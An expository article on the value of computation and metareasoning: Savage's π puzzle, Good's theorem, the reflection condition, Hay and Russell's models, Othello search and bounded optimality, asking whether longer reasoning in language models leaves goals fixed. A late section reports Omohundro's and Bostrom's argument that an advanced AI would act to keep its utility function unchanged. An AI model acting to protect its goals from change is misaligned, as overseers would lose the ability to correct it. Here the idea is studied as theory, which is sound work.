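# Value of computation: does thinking longer leave an agent's goals unchanged?

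## Utilities, estimates and the cost of thinking

The value of computation is the expected improvement in an agent's final choice from a step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. Decision theorists and AI researchers use it to judge whether further thinking is worthwhile. An agent that could calculate it exactly would know which thoughts to pursue and when to stop and act. The theory assumes that thinking can correct an agent's opinion of how good its options are, but doesn't change what the agent counts as good. This assumption is easy to guarantee for an agent defined on paper, but harder for AI systems that reason at length before they answer, because nobody wrote their goals down.

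The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem of the cost of thinking in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). The theory of rational choice he had helped to found requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. In his example, someone can bet on a remote digit of π. Because the definition of π determines every digit, the theory requires the person to compute that digit before betting, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that any attempt to do so would end in paradox, but admitted that he could not prove it.

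Philosophers call the requirement behind the puzzle logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the rules of subjective probability leave no room for uncertainty about mathematics. If the digit is 7, every rational person must assign probability 1 to the statement that it is 7, even if they have never computed it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage in the same year, called the problem "entirely general", and it does extend well beyond π. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which checking only 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency case by case would take a very fast supercomputer some 20 billion years, because the number of cases is 43 digits long.

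Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two problems in Savage's puzzle. The first is how to describe the state of mind of someone who knows what π is but doesn't know the digit in question. The second, which Icard thinks is more pressing, is how to compare different ways of deliberating when deliberating uses up an agent's resources. The value of computation is an attempt to solve the second.

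### Choosing an action and choosing what to compute

In a simple version of the bet, the agent may name one digit or decline to play. It wins €10 if it names the right digit and nothing otherwise. Naming a digit is an *action*, something the agent does in the world, and winning or not winning is an *outcome*. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. Here the utility is the money won in euros, so winning has a utility of 10.

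When an agent is unsure which outcome an action will have, the standard theory ranks the action by its *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two gambles in which a person either loses €10 or wins €20. The first has even chances and an expected utility, counted in euros, of 5. The second has a two-thirds chance of losing and an expected utility of 0, so a person who cares only about money should prefer the first.

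Savage's theory assumes a bettor who already knows the digit. A real bettor who has computed nothing, and has no reason to favour one digit over another, gives each a probability of one tenth, so naming any of them has an expected utility of 1. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) provides notation that distinguishes the two situations. U_i is the utility that action i would turn out to have. μ_i(s) is the agent's *estimate*, meaning its present expectation of U_i, where s is the list of everything it has computed so far. If the digit is 7, then U_7 is 10 and the U of every other digit is 0, even before anyone does any arithmetic. The estimates all start at 1. Once the agent has computed the digit, the estimate for 7 is 10 and the other nine are 0.

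A *computation* is a step of thinking that can move estimates in this way. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines computations as steps that update what the agent believes, have no effects outside it, and always cost something. The agent collects its reward only after it stops computing and acts. With the numbers above, an agent that computes the digit ends up with €10 minus the cost, and an agent that guesses can expect €1, so computing is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the equivalent of €9. This threshold is lower than the one in Savage's case, where the computation costs more than the prize, because guessing is free and yields €1 on average.

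The agent therefore has to decide which action to take in the world and which computations, if any, to perform before acting. Hay and colleagues keep these two decisions strictly separate. The second is called *metareasoning*, which Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes as "solving the problem of how to solve the problem". Icard's bettor can guess at once, compute the digit first, or stop to consider which of those two is the better plan. The last option threatens a regress, since considering is itself thinking and has its own cost. Icard nevertheless thinks that decision theory can account for the cost of thinking, and builds on the statistician I. J. Good's insight that a step of thought can be valued like an experiment, which is worth performing when the expected gain from its result exceeds its cost.

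Most metareasoning involves more than a choice between guessing and computing. In Icard's example, a driver has to pick one of two highways. If forced to choose immediately, the driver picks more or less at random. Given a few minutes, the driver can estimate the traffic from the day and the hour, try to remember whether there is construction on either road, or consider which road is more enjoyable to drive. The driver's opinion of the two roads can change during those minutes even though no new information arrives from outside. Some of these thoughts are also more useful than others. Traffic probably matters more than construction, and the driver can know this beforehand without knowing which road they will prefer after thinking about traffic.

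### What can change while an agent thinks

An agent's choice, its estimates and its utilities might each change after it thinks for a while. Discussions of whether reasoning alters an agent's goals easily go wrong when they don't distinguish these three, and the bet on π shows how some can change while others stay the same.

Suppose a quick calculation reveals only that the digit is odd. The estimate for each odd digit doubles to 2, and the estimate for each even digit falls to 0. An agent that was about to say 3 can still say 3, so its estimates have changed but its choice has not. If it then finishes the computation, finds a 7 and switches, its choice has changed too. The estimate for 3 has gone from 1 to 2 to 0, but U_3 was 0 throughout, and the agent's desire for the €10 never changed.

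By contrast, the agent's utilities would change if, halfway through the arithmetic, it came to regard gambling as shameful and preferred not to have the prize. The utility of winning would fall from 10 to a negative number. The agent would then decline the bet because its standard for judging outcomes had changed, even though it had learned nothing new about π.

*Goal invariance* is the claim that this last kind of change never happens, so the utilities stay the same however long the agent thinks. An agent may still drop a long-held plan or reverse itself several times, provided that each change comes from a new estimate of how good the options are by those same utilities.

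Some cases are harder to classify than the bet. A driver who thinks about which highway is more enjoyable may end up preferring a different one. The thinking changed an estimate if the driver already liked that highway more and only had to recall it, but it changed a utility if it produced the liking. Icard writes of changes in "our assessments of utilities", which is the first reading. Anyone who wants goal invariance to hold for people has to show that this reading is correct in a great many such cases.

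The basic axioms of expected utility do not guarantee that an agent's goals stay the same while it thinks. They constrain its preferences among gambles. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and its rankings must not be circular. No gamble may be infinitely better than another, and mixing two gambles in equal proportion with the same third one must not reverse their order. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. But the conditions apply only to its preferences at a single moment. In defending people against charges of irrationality, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that conflicts between preferences held at different times are no evidence of inconsistency, because people change their minds. An agent could therefore satisfy every axiom both before and after thinking, with a different utility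 function each time.

Goal invariance comes instead from how theorists set up the problem of metareasoning. Hay and colleagues list the utilities U_1, U_2 and so on as quantities the agent is uncertain about. They list the available computations separately, as uncertain quantities whose values carry information about the utilities. When the agent performs a computation, it learns one of those values. This may change any of its estimates, but nothing in the set-up allows it to replace one utility with another. Thinking longer therefore leaves such an agent's goals unchanged by construction, just as a chess program's search does not alter the rules for checkmate.

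"Ideal agent" can mean two different things here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question whether a perfectly ideal thinker, with all its information immediately available, would reason or make inferences at all. Savage's theory requires a bettor of this kind, which has no use for computation. In the theory of metareasoning, an ideal agent starts out ignorant of much that follows from what it knows, and every step of thought uses up time or other resources. It is ideal because it draws the right conclusion from each result and puts its effort where the expected return is highest.

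### Trained agents, reasoning text and reasoning budgets

Today's widely used AI systems are built differently. A *trained agent* is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model, training first adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In later rounds, people or programs score the model's answers and actions, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Those scores resemble utilities, but they are part of the training process. No programmer has written a list of outcomes with numbers attached, or a procedure for maximizing those numbers, into the resulting weights. Whether training has nevertheless produced something similar in them is an empirical question.

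A language model produces its output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Developers have used this to let models write out their reasoning before answering. In this reasoning, a model can break a problem into parts, try an approach and abandon it, and build on what it has already worked out. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Developers cannot switch it off in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The reasoning resembles a sequence of computations in the decision theorist's sense because it takes time and money, can change the final answer, and does nothing in the world by itself.

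Users can adjust the amount of this reasoning with a *reasoning budget*, a limit or instruction on how much reasoning text a model may produce before it answers. Earlier models took the budget as a number of tokens. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, converts the software's settings into budgets of 2,048 to 32,000 tokens for some of these models, and notes that Anthropic and Google have since deprecated such numbers in favour of named effort levels. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max, all available on Claude Fable 5.2. The model's weights are the same at every level, so a researcher can ask the same network the same question many times with different amounts of thinking and compare the answers, which is impossible with a person because a person remembers the question.

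Comparing effort levels is an imperfect way to isolate the effect of longer thinking. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the only hard limit is a cap on the whole output, reasoning and answer together. At a given level, a model may reason at length on one attempt and briefly on the next. According to UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models sometimes produce no reasoning at all on easy questions even when the setting is high. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the system writes the effort level into the model's prompt, so changing the level also slightly changes what the model reads. For agents that use tools, the setting affects more than thinking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that higher effort also leads the model to read more files, verify more of its work and go further through a task before checking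 with the user. Some of those steps bring in new information or alter something, which a computation by definition does not. For this reason, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, does not treat every tool call as a computation, since a single call may both return information and click on things.

Trained agents may still behave as the theory describes. A model's reasoning text might only refine its estimates of which answer or action best serves a standard fixed by its weights. But identical weights do not guarantee an identical standard, because the network's behavior depends on both its weights and the text in front of it, and thinking adds to that text. The ideal agent's goals stay fixed because its designers specified the utilities in advance and did not let computation change them. Nobody did either for a trained agent, so what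 must be true of it for its goals to stay fixed too?

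## The view that thinking changes only an ideal agent's estimates

The claim that an ideal agent's goals survive any amount of thinking starts from the idea that thinking can change opinions much as evidence does. Good developed this idea in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), where he relaxed the requirement of logical omniscience so that an implication counts as certain only once the agent has seen it. Until then, the agent can assign the conclusion any reasonable probability and revise that probability as it reasons, without new information from outside. Good called a probability that changes this way a *dynamic probability*.

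Chess was Good's main example. The rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, so a logically omniscient player would never be in doubt, though real players nearly always are. Suppose a player counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and thinks that a knight move will win with probability 0.5, draw with probability 0.3 and lose with probability 0.2. The move has an expected utility of 0.65. The player then looks three moves further ahead, finds that the knight has no escape, and revises the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected utility falls to 0.35, and another move now looks better. Only the probabilities have changed, since the player still values each outcome as before.

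Good's rule allows for Savage's bettor, who can reasonably give each digit of π a probability of one tenth before doing the arithmetic. But it also lets an agent reason its way to any belief it likes, as long as it never sees a contradiction. To show that thinking improves choices rather than just changing them, the theory needs a further constraint on how the probabilities may change.

### Why free thinking cannot lower the expected value of a choice

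Good had supplied most of the argument ten years earlier, in a 1967 note about experiments. He proved that performing a free experiment before choosing never lowers the expected value of an agent's choice. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the proof to an agent that thinks without observing anything.

Suppose an agent's computations so far have brought it to state s. If it chooses now, it takes the action with the highest estimate and expects to get max_i μ_i(s). If it thinks first, it will reach one of several possible states s′, whose probabilities it can assign beforehand, and then take the action with the highest estimate in that state.

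Pick any action i. In every state s′ the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for i, because i is one of the actions under comparison:

max_j μ_j(s′) ≥ μ_i(s′)

What holds in every state also holds on average. Writing E for the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

E[max_j μ_j(s′)] ≥ E[μ_i(s′)]

The proof now needs the *reflection condition*, the requirement that an agent's present estimate equal the average of the estimates it expects to hold after thinking. In symbols, E[μ_i(s′)] = μ_i(s). Substituting this on the right gives

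E[max_j μ_j(s′)] ≥ μ_i(s)

The inequality holds for every action i, including the one that looks best now. The value of thinking first, which is the left-hand side, is therefore at least as great as the value of choosing at once. It is strictly greater if there is any chance that thinking will make the agent prefer another action to its present favourite.

In the bet on π, all ten estimates start at 1, and a free calculation will reveal whether the digit is odd or even. Each digit's estimate will then go to 2 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 1, as the reflection condition requires. But the value of the agent's choice doubles from 1 to 2, because it will be able to name a digit with an estimate of 2 whether the answer is odd or even. The agent therefore expects the highest estimate to rise, even though it doesn't expect any particular digit's estimate to rise.

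Skyrms also gives a picture of the proof. The expected utility of each action, plotted against the probability of some fact, is a straight line. An agent that always picks the best action follows whichever line is on top, so its expected utility is a curve that can only bend upwards. A straight line between two points on this curve never passes below it, and the average expected utility after thinking lies on that line. Skyrms found such a diagram in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Savage published a version of the theorem in 1954.

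### The reflection condition

In Good's 1967 setting, the reflection condition needs no separate defence. The agent performs an experiment and revises its probabilities by the standard rule for learning a new fact, and the average of the revised probabilities always equals the original one. An agent that merely thinks may have only a moment of insight, with no new fact to apply the rule to. Skyrms shows that the proof doesn't depend on how the thinking works, as long as the agent regards it as a legitimate way of forming opinions. He expresses this requirement as the reflection condition, which says that the agent should now give a statement a particular probability, on the supposition that it will end up giving the statement that same probability.

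The step from probabilities to estimates relies on goal invariance. An estimate is a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities. If the utilities stay fixed and the agent's possible probabilities after thinking average to its current ones, its possible estimates average to its current estimate too. If thinking also changed the utilities, this could fail for the estimates even though it held for every probability.

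An agent that violates the condition can lose money to someone who knows no more than it does. Suppose it gives a statement a probability of 0.5 today but is sure that, after a night's thought, it will give 0.7. A bettor buys a ticket from it today for 50 cents that pays €1 if the statement is true, and sells the ticket back tomorrow for 70 cents. The agent loses 20 cents whether or not the statement is true. Skyrms shows that satisfying the condition is necessary and sufficient for avoiding such guaranteed losses when there are finitely many probabilities the agent might hold tomorrow and it will know tomorrow which one it holds. The condition also means that an agent cannot adopt a way of deliberating designed to bring it good news about its favourite option.

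The condition also constrains long trains of thought. If each estimate equals the average of the estimates that might come next, the sequence is a martingale, the usual model of a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Skyrms uses a standard theorem about martingales to show that, with probability one, an agent's probabilities will settle down as it goes on learning. An ideal agent's probabilities may swing back and forth at first, and the agent can never predict which way they will move.

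### A model with utilities that cannot move

The proof compares not thinking with a single bout of thinking that uses no resources. Real deliberation takes many steps, and each step uses resources and affects which step is worth taking next. Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony built their model for this case in 2012. It gives the utilities and the results of computations a joint probability distribution, so the agent learns about the utilities from each result. For instance, a simulated game of Go is a computation that results in a win or a loss, and a win raises the agent's estimate of the move that began the game.

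The agent starts with an empty list of results s, and in any state it has two kinds of option:

- It can perform another computation. This costs c and adds a result to the list.
- It can stop. It then takes the action with the highest estimate and receives a reward equal to that estimate, max_i μ_i(s).

If N is the number of computations the agent performs, its total expected reward is the average of max_i μ_i(s) when it stops, minus c times N. The agent judges policies for thinking only by this total.

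The notation reflects the built-in goal invariance because U_i has an index for the action but none for the agent's thoughts or the time it has spent thinking. Describing an agent whose standard shifts as it thinks would require something like U_i(s), and the reward for stopping could then refer to either the standard the agent began with or the one it ended with. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the model, which also satisfies the reflection condition automatically because the agent changes its estimates only by conditioning on results.

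Hay and colleagues prove that, on average, the best policy for such an agent performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, where the value of perfect information is what the agent would gain by learning every U_i for certain. The best policy therefore stops eventually, with probability one. This bound requires c to be positive. Skyrms points out that an agent who had an endless supply of free information and always took it before acting would never act at all.

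The average length of deliberation has a limit, but a single deliberation may run much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Whenever simulations of the uncertain action have produced as many successes as failures, the agent's estimate is the same as at the start. If another simulation was worth running then, it is worth running now, however many the agent has already run. An unlucky agent can therefore run more simulations than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any step. The agent still values the prize, although someone watching might conclude otherwise.

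### A safe action and a risky one

In the example that Hay and colleagues analyse most fully, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 and a risky action worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent starts out treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It can simulate the risky action as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts c from the value it ends up with. After n simulations with k successes, it estimates the risky action's value as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

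Before any simulation that estimate is 1/2, the same as the safe action's value. One simulation raises it to 2/3 after a success or lowers it to 1/3 after a failure. The two results are equally likely, so the average estimate is still 1/2. But after a success the agent would take the risky action and expect 2/3, and after a failure it would take the safe one and get 1/2. The expected value of its choice is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12, compared with 6/12 before. The gain is 1/12, so the simulation is worth performing if c is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

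If the agent keeps thinking, its choice can reverse. The table shows one success followed by two failures, for an agent that prefers the safe action in a tie.

| Results so far | Estimate for the risky action | Value of the safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | safe |
| success | 2/3 | 1/2 | risky |
| success, failure | 1/2 | 1/2 | safe |
| success, failure, failure | 2/5 | 1/2 | safe |

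The agent switches to the risky action and then back again, but its attitude to risk never changes. Throughout, it values a success at 1, a failure at 0 and the safe action at 0.5. An observer who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that the agent had become bolder and then more cautious.

Now suppose each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.01. Hay and colleagues show that after n simulations, one more can improve the expected value of the choice by at most 0.25/(n + 3). After 22 simulations this bound equals 0.01, so another simulation would bring no net gain, and the bound keeps shrinking as n grows. They also prove that if no single computation would bring a net gain in any state the agent could still reach, no series of computations would either. So the agent runs at most 22 simulations, whatever their results.

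The agent will usually perform far fewer simulations. At most, simulation could reveal the true frequency. Half the time this would be above 1/2, with an average of 3/4 in those cases, and otherwise the agent would take the safe action. Knowing the frequency would thus raise the expected value of the choice from 0.5 to 0.625. Since all the simulations together can gain at most 0.125, and each reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, an agent that thinks sensibly performs at most 12.5 of them on average.

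### The value of computation and the one-step shortcut

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already applied the same idea in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). They treat each step of a game program's search as a decision, just like a move on the board, and measure it in the same utility. They calculate the value of a computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and they subtract the utility lost through everything it goes on to compute. The agent therefore keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then takes the action that looks best.

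The exact value of a step is hard to compute because it assumes that the agent "continues in the best possible way". The agent would have to know every later step it might take and what each would be worth, which is a larger problem than the one it set out to solve. Russell and Wefald therefore used a shortcut, the *single-step assumption*, and valued each computation as if it were the last before acting. They showed in the same paper that the assumption does not hold in general.

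The safe-and-risky example shows where the one-step rule goes wrong. After one success, the estimate for the risky action is 2/3. One more simulation would change it to 3/4 or 1/2, and in neither case would the safe action be strictly better. The rule therefore assigns no gain to another simulation, and the agent stops, however little utility a simulation uses up. But two more simulations could change the agent's choice, since two failures would lower the estimate to 2/5. An agent that simulates once more, and then again only if the first simulation fails, gains 1/60 on average, or about 0.0167. If each simulation uses up 0.01 in utility, this plan uses up about 0.0133 on average. This is less than the gain, so the one-step rule makes the agent stop too early.

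Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best policy would stop, but it often stops too early. They propose an alternative that considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same action.

*Learning to select computations* measured the loss in a task where an agent gathers noisy hints and then predicts one of two outcomes, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A policy the researchers trained came within 5.19% of the best possible score at every penalty they tried for gathering a hint. It scored between 6.78% and 35.8% better than the one-step rule wherever the best policy gathered more than one hint. The paper also describes an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, though two might be, so an official who considers only the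 value of the next simulation may never run the first.

Two agents with the same utilities can therefore think for different lengths of time and choose differently because one has a better rule for stopping. They can also think about different things. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. The agent can learn either uncertain value, but doing so reduces its utility by 0.2. If the known value is very low, the agent would choose the second action without investigating, so it does better to investigate the first, because finding a 1.5 there would change its choice. If the known value is 1, it does better to investigate the second. The value of the third action, which the agent may never take, therefore affects what it should investigate without changing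 its goals.

### The theory in a game program

Russell and Wefald tested the theory on the board game Othello. They compared their program, MGSS*, with alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time. Alpha-beta searches a fixed number of moves ahead and skips any line of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same evaluation function, the formula that scores a position when the search stops. MGSS* won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

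*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; the paper dates from 1990) describes the successor program, MGSS2, which decides separately whether to generate each position. Let α be the estimate of the best move found so far. Examining a line that begins with some other move can help only if it raises that move's estimate above α. The expected benefit is therefore the sum, over every new estimate x greater than α, of (x − α) times the probability of arriving at x. In the safe-and-risky example, α is 1/2 and the only such x is 2/3, with probability 1/2, which gives 1/12 again. MGSS2 ignores any position whose score could not change which move looks best. For the rest, it compares the expected benefit with the loss from taking more time.

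Russell adjusted the cost of time until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent, and then counted positions.

| Opponent | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves ahead | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves ahead | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 won three quarters of its games against the deeper search while examining about one sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are too few to show how much stronger it was, and the position counts leave out the time it spent deciding where to search. Still, a sixtyfold saving is unlikely to be luck. Both programs scored positions with the same formula, so the saving came from choosing which positions to examine.

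Hay and colleagues later found a similar advantage in Go. The leading programs of the time chose which moves to simulate by a method designed for slot machines, where every trial costs money and a player should soon abandon a machine that pays badly. Simulating a move takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad, so there is no reason to avoid bad-looking moves if a closer look might reveal something. Hay and colleagues replaced the slot-machine method with one based on the value of information, and let the program save unused simulations for later moves. The new version won up to 64% of its games against the original on a small board.

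### When waiting has a price

A constant cost c per step is a simplification, since a minute's delay does more harm in an emergency than in a game of Othello. Eric Horvitz studied the case where the cost varies. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, he divides the value of a computation into the value of its result and the cost of obtaining it, which can include delay, memory and the user's difficulty in following the reasoning. He uses Good's distinction between *type I rationality*, which ignores the cost of thinking, and *type II rationality*, which takes it into account.

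Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the method to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay may lead to cardiac arrest, but a needless ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The right decision depends on whether the probability of failure exceeds a certain threshold. The program computes upper and lower limits on that probability and halves the gap between them about every 36 seconds on the hardware of the day. It continues while the expected value of further computation is positive, so it can often stop long before it has an exact answer. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, further computation would have no value once the program had established that the probability lay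 between 0.5 and 0.75.

If the program has to act before then, it should use the average of the probabilities it might finally arrive at. This is the reflection condition stated as an engineering rule.

Treating a patient in respiratory failure is worth less the longer she has waited, and eventually no more than leaving her untreated. The utilities in this case therefore seem to depend on time, contrary to the model of Hay and colleagues. Horvitz and colleagues handle this by counting treatment at each moment as a separate action. Treating her now and treating her in five minutes lead to different outcomes, but the program's ranking of the outcomes, from recovery to cardiac arrest, stays the same. As the benefit of treatment shrinks, the program requires a higher probability of respiratory failure before it recommends a ventilator. A nurse who noticed this might think the program had come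 to care less about the patient, when only the prospects of treatment had worsened.

### From ideal agents to advanced AI

All these results concern agents that cannot change their utilities. An advanced AI system might be able to change its own, by rewriting its program or by thinking in ways that alter its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that such a system would generally try to keep its utility function as it is. It would judge any proposed change by its present utilities, and a future self with different goals would usually score badly by them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity and listed it among the aims that would help an intelligent agent achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom also defended the *orthogonality thesis*, that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with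 nearly any final goal. If that is right, becoming better at reasoning does not in itself push an agent towards different goals.

The proof that free thinking cannot hurt shows why their argument works for an ideal agent. Its opening inequality requires the agent to choose after thinking by the same utilities it had before. Suppose that working out whether the digit of π is odd would also make the bettor want to lose. The bettor would then name a digit it had just ruled out. By its current utilities, thinking would have an expected value of 0 instead of 2, which is worse than the 1 it would expect from guessing immediately. An agent that foresaw this would not do the calculation.

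Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the point precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). An agent has no incentive to change its utility function if it scores possible futures by its current one and correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would behave. An agent that scores each future by the utility function it would have in that future may switch to one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that ignores its own changes when making predictions may alter its goals by accident.

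This goal invariance is weaker than in Hay and colleagues' model, where the utilities cannot change. Omohundro and Bostrom argue only that an agent would have a reason to prevent its goals from changing, and the agent can act on that reason only if it notices the danger in time and can do something about it. They also start with an agent that already has a utility function to protect.

### What the argument assumes

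The case for goal invariance in an ideal agent uses six assumptions.

1. **The agent has one utility function over a fixed set of outcomes.** Otherwise U_i would not be a definite quantity for the estimates to be estimates of. An outcome that first occurs to the agent halfway through its deliberation has no place in the probability distribution it started with.

2. **Thinking acts on estimates only.** In the model of Hay and colleagues, the result of a computation can affect a choice only by changing the expectation of some U_i.

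3. **The reflection condition holds.** The agent trusts its own thinking enough that its present estimates equal the average of its later ones. Skyrms gives cases in which an agent has good reason not to.

4. **Thinking leaves the options as they were.** Apart from the cost of thinking, the same actions are available afterwards and lead to the same outcomes. Where delay changes the outcomes, as it does for the patient in intensive care, the agent has to count acting now and acting later as different actions.

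5. **The final choice maximizes the current estimate.** The agent must also be sure beforehand that it will choose in this way, since the value of thinking depends on what it will do with the result.

6. **The decision to stop serves the same utility.** The agent weighs the cost c against the expected improvement on a single scale. If it enjoyed thinking for its own sake, or stopped whenever it grew bored, its stopping point would reflect a second goal that appears nowhere in U_i.

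## The view that only the standard for judging a program stays fixed

Choosing computations well takes computation, so an agent that considers how best to think faces the same regress as the bettor on π. Any theory of the value of computation has to end this regress somewhere, and one way is to place the standard for good thinking entirely outside the agent.

### The regress and the reflex

Icard traces the worry to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who raised it in 1949 against the idea that intelligent action always requires intelligent thought beforehand. Ryle describes a person who, in reflecting on how to act, considers what is relevant and ignores the rest. If doing this well required him to reflect first on how best to reflect, that reflection would require another before it, and he would never act. Savage ran into the same problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He thought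 it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that any attempt to formalize this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

Hacking saw no paradox. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, his 1967 reply to Savage, he describes a programmer who decides to estimate an answer by random simulation because an exact solution would take too long. The decision takes ten minutes with a pencil, and the computer then runs for hours. Hacking argues that one can count the cost of thinking about thinking through any number of levels if one ignores the cost of the last. Practical estimates of cost are accurate only to within one or two per cent, so the last level "gets rounded off".

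Icard objects that this works for the programmer only because there is a single level of metareasoning and it takes little computation, which isn't guaranteed in other cases. Where the exact value of a computation is harder to find than the best action, the last level takes the most computation. Programs like Russell and Wefald's still make Hacking's assumption, because they reason about their reasoning at only one level and don't count the computation needed to find a good policy for doing so.

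Icard also points out that nobody can consult decision theory before every choice. Consulting it is itself deliberation, and sometimes, according to the theory, an agent shouldn't deliberate, as when a driver approaches a fork in the road at top speed. Something other than deliberation must then settle whether to deliberate. Icard proposes a monitor that needs little computation and has two outputs, think or act, which depend on a few easily detected cues such as how much is at stake.

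If the monitor outputs "act", the agent takes whichever action it currently favours. If it outputs "think", the agent considers a question, and the monitor runs again when the agent has an answer, even if the answer is only that it isn't sure. The question may be about the world or about how to settle an earlier question, so the agent can reason about its reasoning at any level. It never has to do so before acting, because the monitor works like a reflex or a look-up table.

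One of Icard's simulations suggests that a crude rule can be good enough. Agents faced random decision problems with utilities between 0 and 100. Before choosing, they could draw random samples from a model of the situation, with some utility deducted for each sample. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, ranging from one to nine. An eighth looked up the number in a five-line table, which ranged from 1 sample when the deduction was large to 15 when it was small. The look-up incurred the same deduction as one extra sample. Over 100,000 runs, this agent averaged 68.5, against 67.4 for the best of the others. The simulation tests only the table, and Icard leaves the full monitor to later work.

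Icard wrote the table for the agent in this simulation and judged it by the utility the agent obtained. The regress ends because someone outside the agent did the last piece of thinking. It would have restarted if the agent had worked out the table itself.

### The best program for a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian turned this outside judgement into a definition of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A designer chooses the program that generates an agent's actions and computations, rather than choosing each one separately. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program is best.

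Their definition starts with a machine M, which can run a certain set of programs, and a set of environments, each with a probability p(E). A utility function U assigns a number to every possible history of an environment. Running program l on machine M in environment E produces one such history, so the program's expected score is

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(history of E when l runs on M)

where the sum covers all the environments. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on M has a higher V.

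A perfectly rational chess player would make the best move every time, but no program on an ordinary computer can do this under tournament rules. A program that searched to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time. A bounded-optimal program must exist, however, because a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score against a given set of opponents. In a 2016 update, Russell still held that bounded optimality comes closer than earlier definitions to what people informally mean by intelligence.

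The agent no longer faces the regress, because a program doesn't have to justify its own way of thinking. If a reflex scores better than a careful calculation, the best program contains the reflex. But the designer still has to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian expect this to be hard except for very simple machines. The definition therefore moves the work of the last level from the agent to the designer.

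In Hay and colleagues' model the utilities are the agent's own, whereas Russell and Subramanian describe U as "external to the agent and its environment". A program may contain a representation of U but doesn't have to. U is the standard for judging the program, and it stays fixed however long the program runs because nothing the program computes can change it. The definition doesn't require anything inside the program to stay fixed.

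### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It can run several neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. The machine must finish each letter before the next one arrives. A correctly sorted letter has a utility of 1, a missorted letter 0, and a rejected letter something in between.

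In a simplified version, the machine has three networks. The first takes 2 seconds and has an expected utility of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. When the deadline is known, the best program runs only the network with the highest expected utility that can finish in time. For a 5-second deadline this is the second network, and for an 8-second deadline it is the third. Swapping the two programs would lower the expected utility in both cases, because the third network produces nothing within 5 seconds and the second still yields only 0.5 when given 8 seconds, leaving 3 seconds unused.

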